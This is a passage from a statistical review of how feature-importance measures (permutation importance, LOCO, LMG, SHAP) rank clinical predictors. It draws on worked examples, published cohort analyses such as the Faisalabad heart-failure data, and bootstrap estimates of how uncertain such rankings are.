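The order X₁, X₂, X₃ ranks the predictors by how much outcome information each carries, including information it shares with other predictors. This ranking identifies the best single test, but not the best pair for a hospital that can afford two. The top two predictors, X₁ and X₂, together explain 0.77, while X₁ and X₃ explain 0.94, close to the 0.97 that all three explain.

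Ewald and colleagues conclude that no importance score can reveal more than one type of association at once. Their guide opens with an example in which a data scientist models 731 days of bicycle-hire records with a random forest. The model explains 90% of the variation in test data, but permutation importance and LOCO rank its leading predictors in different orders.

Statisticians also disagree about whether LOCO's low scores for correlated predictors are a defect. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO*, call the effect "correlation distortion", because a reader might conclude that the outcome hardly depends on X₁. They suggest dividing each LOCO score by the share of that predictor's variance that the other predictors don't explain. In this example, that gives 0.0475/0.19 = 0.25 for X₁, 0.16 for X₂ and 0.2025 for X₃, which are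 the squared coefficients. However, dividing by 0.19 also makes any error in the LOCO estimate about five times larger.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that whether this is a distortion depends on the aim. In their example of house prices, floor area and the number of rooms overlap. Both should receive lower importance scores if the aim is to measure what each adds uniquely, but not if it is only to find useful predictors.

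Interactions can make the measures disagree even when all the predictors are independent. Ewald and colleagues describe two yes/no predictors, each present half of the time, and an outcome that occurs when exactly one of them is present. Neither predictor is informative alone, but together they determine the outcome completely. Suppose that a numeric outcome rises by 1 when exactly one of the pair is present, and that a third, independent predictor contributes 0.15 to the outcome's variance. Each member of the pair explains 0 alone, scores 0.125 by LMG and scores 0.25 by LOCO. The third predictor scores 0.15 by all three measures, so it ranks first when each predictor is assessed alone and by LMG, but last by LOCO.

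### When the model does not use a predictor

The measures differ most for a predictor that has no role in the model. Suppose the coefficient of X₂ is zero, so that Y = 0.5X₁ + 0.45X₃ + noise, while X₁ and X₂ still have a correlation of 0.9.

| Measure | X₁ | X₂ (unused) | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.500 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 0.399 | 0 | 0.359 |
| LOCO | 0.048 | 0 | 0.203 |
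| Variance explained alone | 0.250 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| LMG | 0.149 | 0.101 | 0.203 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.359 |

Conditional SHAP gives credit to X₂, which the model does not use, and also changes the order of the two predictors that the model does use. If conditional SHAP were calculated for X₁ and X₃ only, X₁ would rank first, with 0.399 against 0.359 for X₃. Including X₂ takes credit from X₁, which then ranks below X₃, although the model and its predictions have not changed.

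In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues saw credit move in this way in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They fitted a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body mass index to the list of predictors to explain, but not to the model. Body mass index still received conditional SHAP values, and the importance of the other four predictors fell.

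LMG has the same property. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider a model that uses one of several identical predictors. That predictor's score is its squared coefficient divided by the number of copies. If the example contained only X₁ and X₃, X₁ would score 0.25, but five copies of it would each score 0.25/5 = 0.05. A predictor can therefore drop in the ranking just because a laboratory reports it in several forms.

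Ordinary permutation importance gives X₂ a score of zero in this example, even though X₂ alone explains as much variance as X₃. Ewald and colleagues link permutation importance to whether a predictor is associated with the outcome on its own. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that this is mistaken when the model makes the best possible predictions, because such a model does not use any predictor that adds nothing to the others. The example supports their argument, but a model fitted to a small cohort may predict much less well than the best possible one.

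### Is credit for an unused predictor a flaw?

Janzing and colleagues consider it a flaw when a method assigns importance to an input that the algorithm never reads, because changing that input has no effect on the output. Zhu and Apley agree and call it a severe drawback.

They also object to any rule that makes the scores add up to the variance of the predictions. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each had a coefficient of 0.5 but their correlation was −0.9. Their effects would mostly cancel, and LMG would give each a score of only 0.025. A reader would conclude that neither matters much, even though changing either one alone would change the outcome as much as before. This would be especially misleading if clinicians could later control the two separately.

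Regression analysts had the same argument before SHAP existed. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, compares LMG with PMVD, which also averages gains in explained variance over all orders of entering the predictors but weights the orders unequally. For a correlated pair, PMVD gives an order more weight when the predictor that enters later adds little. X₂ adds nothing after X₁, so the order with X₂ second gets all the weight, and the scores become 0.25 for X₁, 0 for X₂ and 0.2025 for X₃. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) extends PMVD to nonlinear models. It borrows the term "Shapley's joke" for the credit that a variable outside the model can receive.

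According to Coleman, another reason to prefer LMG is that a predictor with a coefficient of zero may still matter by acting through another predictor. For example, if obesity raised the risk of stroke only by raising blood pressure, its coefficient would be zero in a model that included blood pressure. But LMG uses only variances and correlations, so it would give obesity the same score if obesity and blood pressure were correlated for some other reason.

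Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional SHAP on different grounds. They argue that when predictors are closely related, someone can rewrite a model so that it no longer uses one of them but still makes the same predictions. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. In the retrained network, the marginal SHAP value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values remained similar. Marginal SHAP would therefore have hidden a dependence that had barely changed in practice.

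This argument is strongest for near-perfect duplicates. If X₂ were an exact copy of X₁, the model would make the same predictions with 0.5X₁ or 0.5X₂, and calling X₂ "unused" would describe only how someone wrote the formula. Owen and Prieur also find it reasonable for two such predictors to get equal scores. At a correlation of 0.9, the two are no longer interchangeable, because replacing X₁ with X₂ would reduce the explained variance by 0.0475.

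Marginal SHAP can also mislead about predictors that the model does use. Frye and colleagues simulated two yes/no predictors, which they likened to disease severity and treatment intensity, with death as the outcome. Sicker patients usually had more intensive treatment, and among equally sick patients, intensive treatment slightly lowered mortality. When they used SHAP to divide the model's accuracy between the two predictors, the marginal version gave treatment a negative share, as if knowing the treatment made predictions worse. This happened because marginal SHAP gave too much weight to combinations that were uncommon in the data. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional SHAP, says marginal values remain popular because they are simpler to compute and have easy-to-use software.

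Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, they fitted a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then reset each applicant's predictors to their average values in order of SHAP value. The marginal order lowered the predicted risk much faster. It had to, because in a linear model, resetting a predictor to its average changes the log odds by exactly its marginal SHAP value.

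The other task was closer to a search for risk factors. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that was the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP. At every position in the ranking, conditional SHAP had found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP. Marginal SHAP assigns no importance to a gene that the lasso dropped in favour of a correlated one, even if the dropped gene contributed to the response. Switching to an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, let the model itself spread weight across correlated genes.

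The gene experiment shows that crediting an unused predictor can correct a model's mistake, but in the example with X₂, the credit goes to a predictor that the true model rightly ignores. Conditional SHAP cannot distinguish these cases because it depends only on the fitted model and the relationships among the predictors. In a clinical ranking, a high conditional score for a predictor that the model dropped is a reason to examine the whole correlated group, but not evidence that the predictor adds anything to the others.

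## What have comparisons on clinical data found?

Nobody knows the true model in a real cohort, so comparing importance measures can show how closely they agree but not which one is right. The public heart-failure cohort from Faisalabad, Pakistan, is especially useful because several analysts have ranked the same predictors in the same patients.

### The Faisalabad heart-failure cohort

The cohort consists of 194 men and 105 women, aged 40 to 95, who received treatment for advanced heart failure at two hospitals between April and December 2015. Of these 299 patients, 96 died during follow-up, which lasted 4 to 285 days.

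In *Survival analysis of heart failure patients*, Ahmad, Munir and colleagues (2017) fitted a Cox model with 11 predictors. They split ejection fraction and platelet count into three bands each, and creatinine into normal and high (above 1.5 mg/dL). The model therefore had 13 coefficients, with about seven deaths per coefficient. Chicco and Jurman later ranked the same predictors with univariable tests, a random forest and a logistic regression that also included the month in which each patient's follow-up ended.

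The table compares five of the resulting rankings. Ahmad and colleagues published coefficients, not a ranking, so the Cox column sorts their predictors by the size of z, the coefficient divided by its standard error. For a predictor with several bands, it uses the largest z. The Mann–Whitney test takes one predictor at a time and compares its values in patients who died and patients who survived.

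| Predictor | Cox model (size of z) | Mann–Whitney test | Forest, accuracy | Forest, impurity | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 (4.81) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ejection fraction | 2 (4.36) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Serum creatinine | 3 (3.01) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Serum sodium | 4 (2.79) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Anaemia | 5 (2.59) | 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | 6 (2.33) | 5 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
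| Platelets | 7 (1.62) | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Creatine kinase | 8 (1.41) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Sex | 9 (0.80) | 10 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Smoking | 10 (0.77) | 9 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| Diabetes | 11 (0.45) | 11 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Age, ejection fraction and creatinine are the top three in every column. Ejection fraction and creatinine also led Chicco and Jurman's two other univariable lists, one based on correlation coefficients and the other on chi-square tests.

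Only the chi-square list ranks sodium (p = 0.0040) ahead of age (p = 0.0060). All its p-values are multiples of 1/2001, as they are when R, the statistical software the study used, estimates a p-value from 2,000 random tables. Seven of those tables were at least as extreme as the real one for sodium, and eleven were for age, so a second run could easily reverse their order. Creatinine and ejection fraction tie at 0.0005, the lowest value this method can give.

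Rank correlations between the columns range from 0.54 (Mann–Whitney test and logistic regression) to 0.95 (Mann–Whitney test and Cox model). Chicco and Jurman calculated a correlation of 0.73 between the two forest measures and described those rankings as highly similar.

However, most of that similarity comes from the top three predictors. Among the other eight, the correlation is only 0.29 between the two forest measures and exactly 0 between the Cox model and the forest's accuracy measure.

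Sorting the Cox results by hazard ratio would give yet another order. Age would drop from first to last, because its hazard ratio is only 1.05 per year. Its hazard ratio is 1.73 for a difference of one standard deviation, about 12 years.

Chicco and Jurman also fitted models to creatinine and ejection fraction alone, and concluded that two predictors can do better than all 11. For the random forest, this depends on the measure used. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which scores yes/no predictions from −1 to 1. With two predictors instead of 11, the forest's coefficient rose from 0.384 to 0.418, but its AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.698. For gradient boosting, both scores improved. The nine lower-ranked predictors may therefore still help a random forest order patients by risk, even if they add little to its yes/no predictions.

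### Why anaemia ranks fifth in one analysis and last in another

In the Cox model, anaemia had a hazard ratio of 1.77 (p = 0.0096). When Chicco and Jurman combined their two forest rankings, anaemia tied with diabetes for last place.

The two analyses use different outcomes. The Cox model accounts for when each patient died. The forest predicts only whether a patient died during follow-up, so it treats a survivor followed for one month the same as one followed for nine months.

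The forest's accuracy measure is also too coarse to rank weak predictors. In a cohort of 299, each patient accounts for 0.0033 of accuracy. Creatinine's score of 0.0378 therefore corresponds to about 11 additional misclassified patients. Ejection fraction's score corresponds to about ten, age's to about five and sodium's to about two. The other seven scores range from 0.0016 for sex to −0.0017 for high blood pressure, a difference of about half a patient or less from zero. Their order means very little, so anaemia's low rank is not evidence against the Cox result.

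Anaemia has only a weak association with death before adjustment. It was present in 46 of the 96 patients who died (48%) and 83 of the 203 who survived (41%), an odds ratio of 1.3. The count of 46 matches the public data file and the original article's breakdown by ejection fraction, but a table in the same article gives 54, which would raise the odds ratio to 1.9.

A summary can hide agreement between methods, as happened with sodium. The abstract by Ahmad and colleagues lists age, kidney dysfunction, blood pressure, ejection fraction and anaemia as significant risk factors, but omits sodium, which had a smaller p-value (0.0052) than either anaemia or blood pressure (0.0195). Chicco and Jurman repeated this list when they compared their results with the earlier study. They therefore reported the disagreements over anaemia and blood pressure but missed the agreement over sodium, which came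 fourth in the Cox model and tied for fourth in their combined forest ranking.

### What the two forest measures computed

Chicco and Jurman's accuracy measure was probably permutation importance, although they describe it as the fall in accuracy when a predictor "is removed", which sounds like LOCO. They report accuracy decrease and impurity decrease, which are the two built-in measures in R's random forest software. That software calculates accuracy decrease by permuting each predictor's values among the out-of-bag patients, according to the documentation for caret, an R package for building prediction models.

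The distinction should make little difference here because the predictors are almost uncorrelated. In a random 209 of the 299 patients, the strongest correlation between any two of the six numeric predictors was −0.14, between creatinine and sodium (Rivera, 2024, *CLASE 10. Regresión Logística Binaria Múltiple en R*, a class handout).

Weak correlation also means that correlated predictors, a common explanation, cannot account for the disagreement between the two forest measures. A better explanation is that impurity importance is biased towards predictors with many distinct values. All six numeric predictors rank above all five yes/no predictors on impurity importance. Sodium, the lowest numeric predictor, scores 6.49, while high blood pressure, the highest yes/no predictor, scores 1.13.

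Creatine kinase and platelets gain the most from impurity scoring, ranking fourth and fifth with scores 61% and 57% of creatinine's. But neither differed clearly between patients who died and patients who survived (p = 0.68 and 0.43 in the Mann–Whitney test), and shuffling either one changed the number of patients the forest classified correctly by less than 0.25. If the forest had found a useful threshold in these predictors that the Mann–Whitney test missed, shuffling them should have reduced its accuracy more.

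### What the logistic regression ranked

Chicco and Jurman describe the scores from their logistic regression as coefficients. All of them are positive, including 4.14 for ejection fraction, even though patients with a higher ejection fraction were more likely to survive. A coefficient of 4.14 would also be implausibly large, because it would multiply the odds of death by 63 for every extra percentage point of ejection fraction.

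The scores are more likely to be absolute values of test statistics. Rivera fitted a logistic regression to the same predictors plus days of follow-up. Ejection fraction had a coefficient of −0.075 and a z statistic of −3.92, close in size to its score of 4.14. According to its documentation, caret scores linear models by the absolute value of the t-statistic, which, like the z statistic, is the coefficient divided by its standard error. If Chicco and Jurman used a function of this kind, their ranking reflects the strength of the evidence for each predictor, as a ranking by p-value does.

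This would also help to explain why sodium fell to last place. Rivera estimated a coefficient of −0.073 for sodium, close to the −0.066 in the Cox model. But the new estimate was much less precise, with a standard error of 0.053 compared with 0.024 in the Cox model, so z shrank from −2.79 to −1.37.

Part of the lost precision comes from using 209 patients instead of 299. The rest may come from how the models use follow-up time. At each death, a Cox model compares the patient who died with everyone still alive and under observation. A logistic regression that includes follow-up time in effect compares patients who died at a given point with the smaller group who were still alive when their follow-up ended at about the same point.

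Lower precision does not fully explain sodium's last place, because sodium still ranked fifth of the 11 clinical predictors in Rivera's model. But the lower ranks mean little anyway. If the published scores are z statistics, only ejection fraction, creatinine and age exceed 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. A predictor with no association would score about 0.8 on average. The five lowest scores run from 0.79 for high blood pressure to 0.54 for sodium, so the gap between seventh and eleventh place could easily be noise.

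### Why follow-up time is a misleading predictor

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Failure Clinical Records* page, where the Faisalabad data are publicly available, labels the number of days of follow-up as a "Feature", like age or creatinine. An analyst who puts every feature into a model will therefore include it. In Rivera's regression, follow-up time was the strongest predictor, with a z of −5.75.

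Follow-up time predicts death so well because death ends follow-up. Patients who died had an average of 71 days of follow-up, compared with 158 days for survivors. Of the patients with less than 30 days, 89% died. A doctor who meets a new patient cannot know how long follow-up will last.

As an extreme example, suppose a study enrols everyone on the same day and ends 200 days later. Every survivor has 200 days of follow-up, and everyone who died has fewer. A model that includes follow-up time could separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1, even if the deaths were random. In the Faisalabad cohort the separation is weaker, because survivors' follow-up also varied.

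Chicco and Jurman left follow-up time out of their main rankings. When they added the follow-up month to a logistic regression with creatinine and ejection fraction, the Matthews correlation coefficient reached 0.616, compared with 0.418 for their best model without follow-up time. They interpreted the improvement as evidence that follow-up time is important. But much of the improvement is probably due to the follow-up month containing information about the outcome, so a hospital could not expect the same accuracy for new patients.

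A Cox model avoids this problem because it does not treat follow-up time as a predictor.

### Knowledge about contraception in northern Ghana

Another small study shows how researchers can mistake a possible bias in a measure for a discovery about the predictor. Lasong, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *Contraceptive ever-use among women of reproductive age in Northern Ghana*, surveyed women at three clinics in Tamale. They modelled whether 387 women had ever used contraception, and 219 had. The outcome is a behaviour rather than a disease, but the sample size and methods are typical of clinical rankings.

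They fitted a logistic regression, a lasso and a random forest. One predictor was a knowledge score, the number of correct answers to six questions about contraceptive methods. Another was an attitude score, which counted how many of six negative beliefs about family planning a woman rejected. Most of the others were yes/no factors.

| Predictor | Distinct values | Odds ratio | p-value | Impurity score | Impurity rank |
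|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude score | 7 | 1.53 per point | < 0.001 | 30.0 | 1 |
| Knowledge score | 6 | 1.05 per point | 0.642 | 24.7 | 2 |
| Education above primary | 2 | 2.72 | < 0.001 | 9.4 | 3 |
| Age group | 3 | 0.97 | 0.907 | 9.0 | 4 |
| Health worker is main source of information | 2 | 2.07 | 0.022 | 8.7 | 5 |
| Cultural barriers | 2 | 0.94 | 0.804 | 7.9 | 6 |
| Medium wealth (compared with poor) | 2 | 0.66 | 0.135 | 7.2 | 7 |
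| Rich (compared with poor) | 2 | 0.49 | 0.019 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Problems with health workers' attitudes | 2 | 0.98 | 0.957 | 5.7 | 9 |
| Has a living child | 2 | 2.95 | 0.020 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Employed | 2 | 1.84 | 0.200 | 3.4 | 11 |
| Married | 2 | 0.51 | 0.309 | 2.7 | 12 |

The rank correlation between the impurity scores and the p-values is only about 0.2. The knowledge score ranks second by impurity, but its odds ratio is 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.30), and the lasso shrank its coefficient almost to zero.

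Lasong and colleagues suggest that knowledge has a non-linear effect, or that it matters only in combination with other factors. For example, knowledge might lead to contraceptive use only among women who also have a positive attitude and contact with a health worker. A regression without interaction terms would miss this, while a forest could detect it. They say they did not test this explanation, which would require a regression with those interactions.

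A simpler explanation, that impurity importance favours predictors with more distinct values, fits the table at least as well. Attitude and knowledge have the most distinct values and rank first and second. Age group, the only other predictor with more than two values, ranks fourth despite a p-value of 0.907 and a lasso coefficient of exactly zero. Impurity importance would favour all three even if knowledge and age group were useless.

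How common a factor is also affects its impurity score. The three lowest-ranked predictors are having a child, employment and marriage. About 90% of the women gave the same answer for each, so a split on any of these predictors separates only a few women from the rest. Having a child has the largest odds ratio in the regression but ranks tenth.

The forest's accuracy is the best evidence for Lasong and colleagues' explanation. Its AUC was 0.865 on out-of-bag women, compared with 0.727 for the logistic regression. They tested the regression on the same women they had used to fit it, which should have favoured it. The forest may therefore have found a real pattern that the regression could not represent.

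Even so, the higher AUC measures the performance of the forest as a whole. The extra accuracy could come from an interaction between attitude and education, for example, with no contribution from knowledge. Calculating permutation importance on the out-of-bag women, or fitting a second forest without the knowledge score, would show whether knowledge contributed.

Lasong and colleagues also note that the six knowledge questions are only weakly related to each other (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.31), and suggest that a forest may be more sensitive to such a mixed score. But both the forest and the regression used only the total score, not the answers to individual questions, so the forest could not separate useful questions from useless ones.

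The lasso ranking has a different problem, which is that it depends on the units of the predictors. Lasong and colleagues rank the predictors by the size of their lasso coefficients, which puts education first (0.876) and attitude sixth (0.379). Attitude ranks low because its coefficient is for one point on a scale from 0 to 6. Moving from the bottom of that scale to the top changes the log odds by 2.27, far more than education does.

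### When the methods agree

Agreement between two methods is more convincing when neither affects what the other can find. In *Leveraging Machine Learning to Assess Post-COVID-19 Glycemic Control in Diabetic Patients*, Lluberes-Contreras, Figueroa-Santiago and colleagues (2026) used data from 93,320 American adults with diabetes to predict which patients would have a statistically significant change in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, after a COVID-19 infection. They report that feature importance and SHAP highlighted body mass index, insulin use, age and indicators of socioeconomic status.

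Their procedure made agreement between the measures likely. They first removed one predictor from most pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more, which left fewer near-duplicates that the measures could rank differently. They then used permutation importance to choose the top 15 predictors and fitted the final random forest with clinically reviewed predictors from that list. They applied SHAP to this final model, so its ranking could not include any predictor that permutation importance had excluded.

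The agreement in the Faisalabad cohort is stronger evidence. The single-predictor tests, the Cox model and the random forest worked in very different ways, and none was used to select predictors for the others, yet all of them ranked creatinine and ejection fraction in the top three. Chicco and Jurman also applied seven ranking methods to 100 random subsets, each with 70% of the patients, and the same two predictors ranked highest in the combined results. But these analyses all use the same 299 patients, so they cannot show whether the two would rank highest in another hospital.

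### Disagreements in large datasets

Comparing the methods on a very large dataset tests whether small samples are the only reason their rankings disagree. In *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP*, Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues compared three measures using Dutch general-practice records from 289,082 patients aged 60 or over, of whom 5,623 (1.9%) died within 90 days of a visit.

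In one study, researchers used a lasso to choose 50 predictors from patients' records, then refitted the model with those 50 and got an AUC of 0.78. They ranked the predictors by coefficient, by permutation importance and by SHAP, and averaged the scores over three cross-validation folds.

The three top fives contained nine different predictors. Only two, a recent corneal ulcer and a recent vascular disorder of the pelvis, appeared in all three. The largest differences they highlight involve two cancer drugs:

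| Predictor | Rank by coefficient | Rank by permutation | Rank by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goserelin in the previous 30 days | 45 | 27 | 4 |
| Temozolomide in the previous year | 13 | 4 | 11 |

Some of this disagreement arises because permutation importance, unlike a coefficient, depends on how common a factor is. Markus and colleagues also measured permutation importance as a loss of accuracy, which works poorly for rare outcomes. A model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 98.1% of the time, and a model fitted to so few deaths probably gives very few patients a risk near a 50% cut-off.

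Small numbers of patients may still affect the SHAP ranking, even though the dataset is huge. Markus and colleagues calculated SHAP values for random samples of 1,000 patients because the values take a long time to compute. If one patient in 1,000 took goserelin, such a sample would have a 37% chance of including nobody who took it, so the rank of a rare predictor could change considerably from one sample to the next. A corneal ulcer in the previous 30 days is presumably rare as well, so even its coefficient may be based on few patients.

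Markus and colleagues warn readers not to interpret the leading predictors as risk factors, since the ranking only describes one model.

In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) report a more extreme disagreement. They combined 353,680 records from two sources and predicted diabetes with a model that merges the outputs of a random forest and two boosted-tree models. High blood pressure ranked first of the 12 predictors by SHAP and last by permutation importance.

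The rank correlation between SHAP and permutation importance was −0.46. A third method, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each patient's prediction, had a rank correlation of 0.24 with SHAP and 0.15 with permutation importance. These figures come from the article's abstract, but its introduction gives 0.11 as the highest correlation between any two methods, so the exact values are uncertain.

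Kishore and Navaneethan note that none of these correlations is statistically significant. With only 12 predictors, a correlation would have to exceed 0.576 in either direction to reach the usual threshold. Adding patients would not change this cutoff, because it depends on the number of predictors. The test is for whether two unrelated lists of 12 could correlate this strongly by chance, not whether high blood pressure would keep its ranks in another sample of patients.

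A shortage of patients is very unlikely to explain the difference between first and last place for high blood pressure, as the test set alone had 70,736 records. Kishore and Navaneethan attribute the difference to interactions and correlation. They say high blood pressure gets a high SHAP value because it often occurs with high cholesterol and hypertension, while shuffling it barely reduces the model's performance because related predictors contain the same information.

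This account may be incomplete. A predictor with large SHAP values changes the model's predictions a lot, so shuffling its values should usually change the predictions too. If accuracy hardly falls, most of the changed predictions may stay on the same side of the cut-off, or the predictor may change predictions without making them more accurate.

The way the data were combined is another possible cause. High blood pressure and hypertension are two names for the same condition, which suggests that one column came from each source. When a source lacked a column, Kishore and Navaneethan filled it with the median value. If the two columns came from different sources, no record would have real values for both, and the model could use the filled-in values to identify a record's source. The importance score for high blood pressure might then reflect how well it identifies the source as well as how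 well it predicts diabetes.

The same procedure affected the most informative blood tests, HbA1c and blood glucose, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes. Both were missing from all 253,680 survey records, so about 72% of the training records contained a median in place of a real result. A model trained only on records with both tests had an AUC of 0.978, compared with 0.848 for the combined model. Kishore and Navaneethan report that the filled-in values also lowered the SHAP values of these two tests. This would make it easier for a weaker predictor such as high blood pressure to rank first, and adding more survey records would worsen the problem.

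## How much does a ranking change with a different sample of patients?

If two teams each recruit 300 patients from the same hospital and use the same model and importance measure, their rankings will usually differ. How much they differ depends on the number of patients, how far apart the predictors' true importances are, and how strongly the predictors are correlated.

### How often two correlated predictors swap

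A small calculation shows how often chance alone reverses an order. Suppose a numeric outcome depends on two standardised predictors:

Y = 0.5X₁ + 0.4X₂ + noise.

The noise has variance 1, and the predictors have correlation ρ. A team fits a linear regression to data from n patients and ranks the predictors by their estimated coefficients, b₁ and b₂. X₁ should rank first, but the order reverses in any sample where b₁ − b₂ is negative.

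To find the variance of b₁ − b₂, we can rewrite the two terms using the predictors' average and half their difference:

b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ = (b₁ + b₂) × (X₁ + X₂)/2 + (b₁ − b₂) × (X₁ − X₂)/2.

Now b₁ − b₂ is the coefficient of one new predictor, (X₁ − X₂)/2, which is uncorrelated with the average. The variance of such a coefficient is approximately the noise variance divided by n times the predictor's own variance. The new predictor has a variance of (1 − ρ)/2, so

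variance of (b₁ − b₂) = 2/(n(1 − ρ)).

With a correlation of 0.9 and 100 patients, this is 0.2, which gives a standard deviation of 0.447. The true difference of 0.1 is only 0.22 standard deviations above zero, so the estimate falls below zero in 41% of samples. The same calculation gives the other reversal rates:

| Patients | No correlation | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
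| 100 | 24% | 31% | 41% |
| 300 | 11% | 19% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 6% | 24% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1% |

With 100 patients and highly correlated predictors, the ranking is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, which would reverse the order in 50% of samples. A correlation of 0.9 affects the order as much as losing nine-tenths of the patients. To reduce the reversal rate to 5%, a team would need about 540 patients if the predictors were uncorrelated and about 5,400 if their correlation were 0.9.

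Statisticians call this loss of precision "variance inflation". The variance inflation factor of a coefficient is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that predictor's variance that the other predictors explain. Here the factor is 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.3, so each coefficient's standard error is 2.3 times what it would be without the correlation.

The variance of the difference grows even more, by a factor of ten, because a sample that makes b₁ too high usually makes b₂ too low. The sum of the two estimates is much more precise. With 100 patients, it has a standard deviation of only 0.10 around its true value of 0.9. The team can therefore be confident that the pair matters, but it has few patients in whom the two predictors differ enough to show which one matters more.

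A ranking can change with the sample even when the model fits well. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) consider a linear model that reproduces its target perfectly from two predictors with correlation ρ. They prove that a small error that strengthens one predictor's association with the target and weakens the other's is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ) in the coefficients.

A different importance measure would not help here either. In a linear regression with two predictors, the gap between their correlations with the outcome is 1 − r times the gap between their standardised coefficients, where r is the correlation between the predictors in that sample. The two gaps always have the same sign, so the rankings from univariable correlation, LOCO on the same patients and LMG all reverse in the same samples as the ranking by standardised coefficients.

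Yes/no outcomes carry less information per patient. In a logistic regression, a patient with risk p contributes roughly p(1 − p) times as much information as a patient in this example. In the Belgrade cohort, 53 of 506 patients were admitted for heart failure, so the whole cohort carries about as much information as 47 patients in this example. Two predictors with log-odds coefficients of 0.5 and 0.4 would swap places in roughly 31% of such cohorts if they were uncorrelated, and in 44% if their correlation were 0.9.

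Chance also exaggerates the apparent effect of whichever predictor ranks first. *Simple Bootstrap and Simulation Approaches to Quantifying Reliability of High-Dimensional Feature Selection*, the summary of a talk, warns that a feature's estimated effect is unreliable when researchers chose the feature because it was a "winner". In samples of 100 patients where the two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, the larger estimated coefficient averages 0.63 and the smaller averages 0.27, although neither true coefficient is above 0.5. A typical chart would therefore show one predictor clearly ahead, even though the true values are close together.

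### Bootstrapping the ranks

Researchers with a real cohort don't know the true coefficients and usually cannot recruit a second cohort. They can imitate new samples with the bootstrap, which draws patients at random from the existing cohort.

In 2010, a user of the R mailing list asked how to compare hazard ratios for variables on very different scales, some ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 and others from 5,000 to 9,000. Harrell (2010), in *Problem comparing hazard ratios*, suggested starting with the bootstrapped ranks of their likelihood-ratio chi-square statistics. The procedure is:

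1. Fit the model to the cohort, calculate the importance scores and rank the predictors.
2. Draw a new sample of n patients with replacement, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Refit the model to the new sample and rank the predictors again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. For each predictor, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of its ranks as a 95% rank interval.

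The manual for Harrell's software includes code for checking how much a ranking changes between samples, written for a researcher who "wants to make a big deal about a variable" because it has the highest score. The example simulates 300 observations with 12 independent predictors, whose true coefficients are evenly spaced from 1 to 12. These conditions make ranking easy, but each coefficient still has a standard error of about 1.8, so the two strongest predictors would change places in about 35% of samples.

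Some studies refit the model on random subsets instead, as Chicco and Jurman did in the Faisalabad cohort. Subsets that each contain 70% of a cohort share most of their patients, so their rankings differ less than rankings from independent cohorts would. For an average or a regression coefficient, the spread across 70% subsets is only about 65% of the spread across new full-size cohorts.

### Why bootstrapped ranks can be overconfident

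Hall and Miller proved in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) that the ordinary bootstrap can misstate the uncertainty in ranks, even in very large samples. It works only when the true values are far enough apart for the sample size, and in the middle of a clinical ranking they are often tied or nearly tied.

Every resample is drawn from the same cohort, so they all share its chance errors. Suppose two teams each study 100 patients from the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.9. One team's estimate of b₁ − b₂ is one standard deviation too high, and the other's is one standard deviation too low. X₁ would rank first in about 89% of the first team's resamples and about 22% of the second team's. Across new samples, X₁ would rank first 59% of the time.

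In an example from Hall and Miller, five variables are exactly tied, so each variable's rank should have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. If one variable's estimate is one standard error too high and the other four are exact, the bootstrap gives that variable a mean rank of 1.95 with a variance of 1.4. The bootstrap therefore ranks the variable too high and makes its position look more certain than it is.

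In large samples, the ordinary bootstrap still correctly identifies which ranks a variable could take, but it gives them the wrong probabilities.

As a remedy, Hall and Miller draw smaller resamples, with m patients instead of n. Smaller resamples give noisier estimates, so a small accidental gap between two tied variables has less influence on their order. In their simulation of 1,000 observations of ten variables, five tied at the top and five tied at the bottom, resamples of 300 gave rank distributions closer to the truth than resamples of 1,000.

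They also applied the method to 75 secondary schools in New South Wales, ranked by the percentage of final-year exams in which students earned a credit. The ordinary bootstrap gave 95% intervals averaging more than 14 places wide. When the resamples contained 35.5% of each school's exams, the intervals were 58% longer on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks. In a note on the article, Harrell says that more accurate intervals would be at least as long as the ordinary ones in this example, and that m is difficult to estimate.

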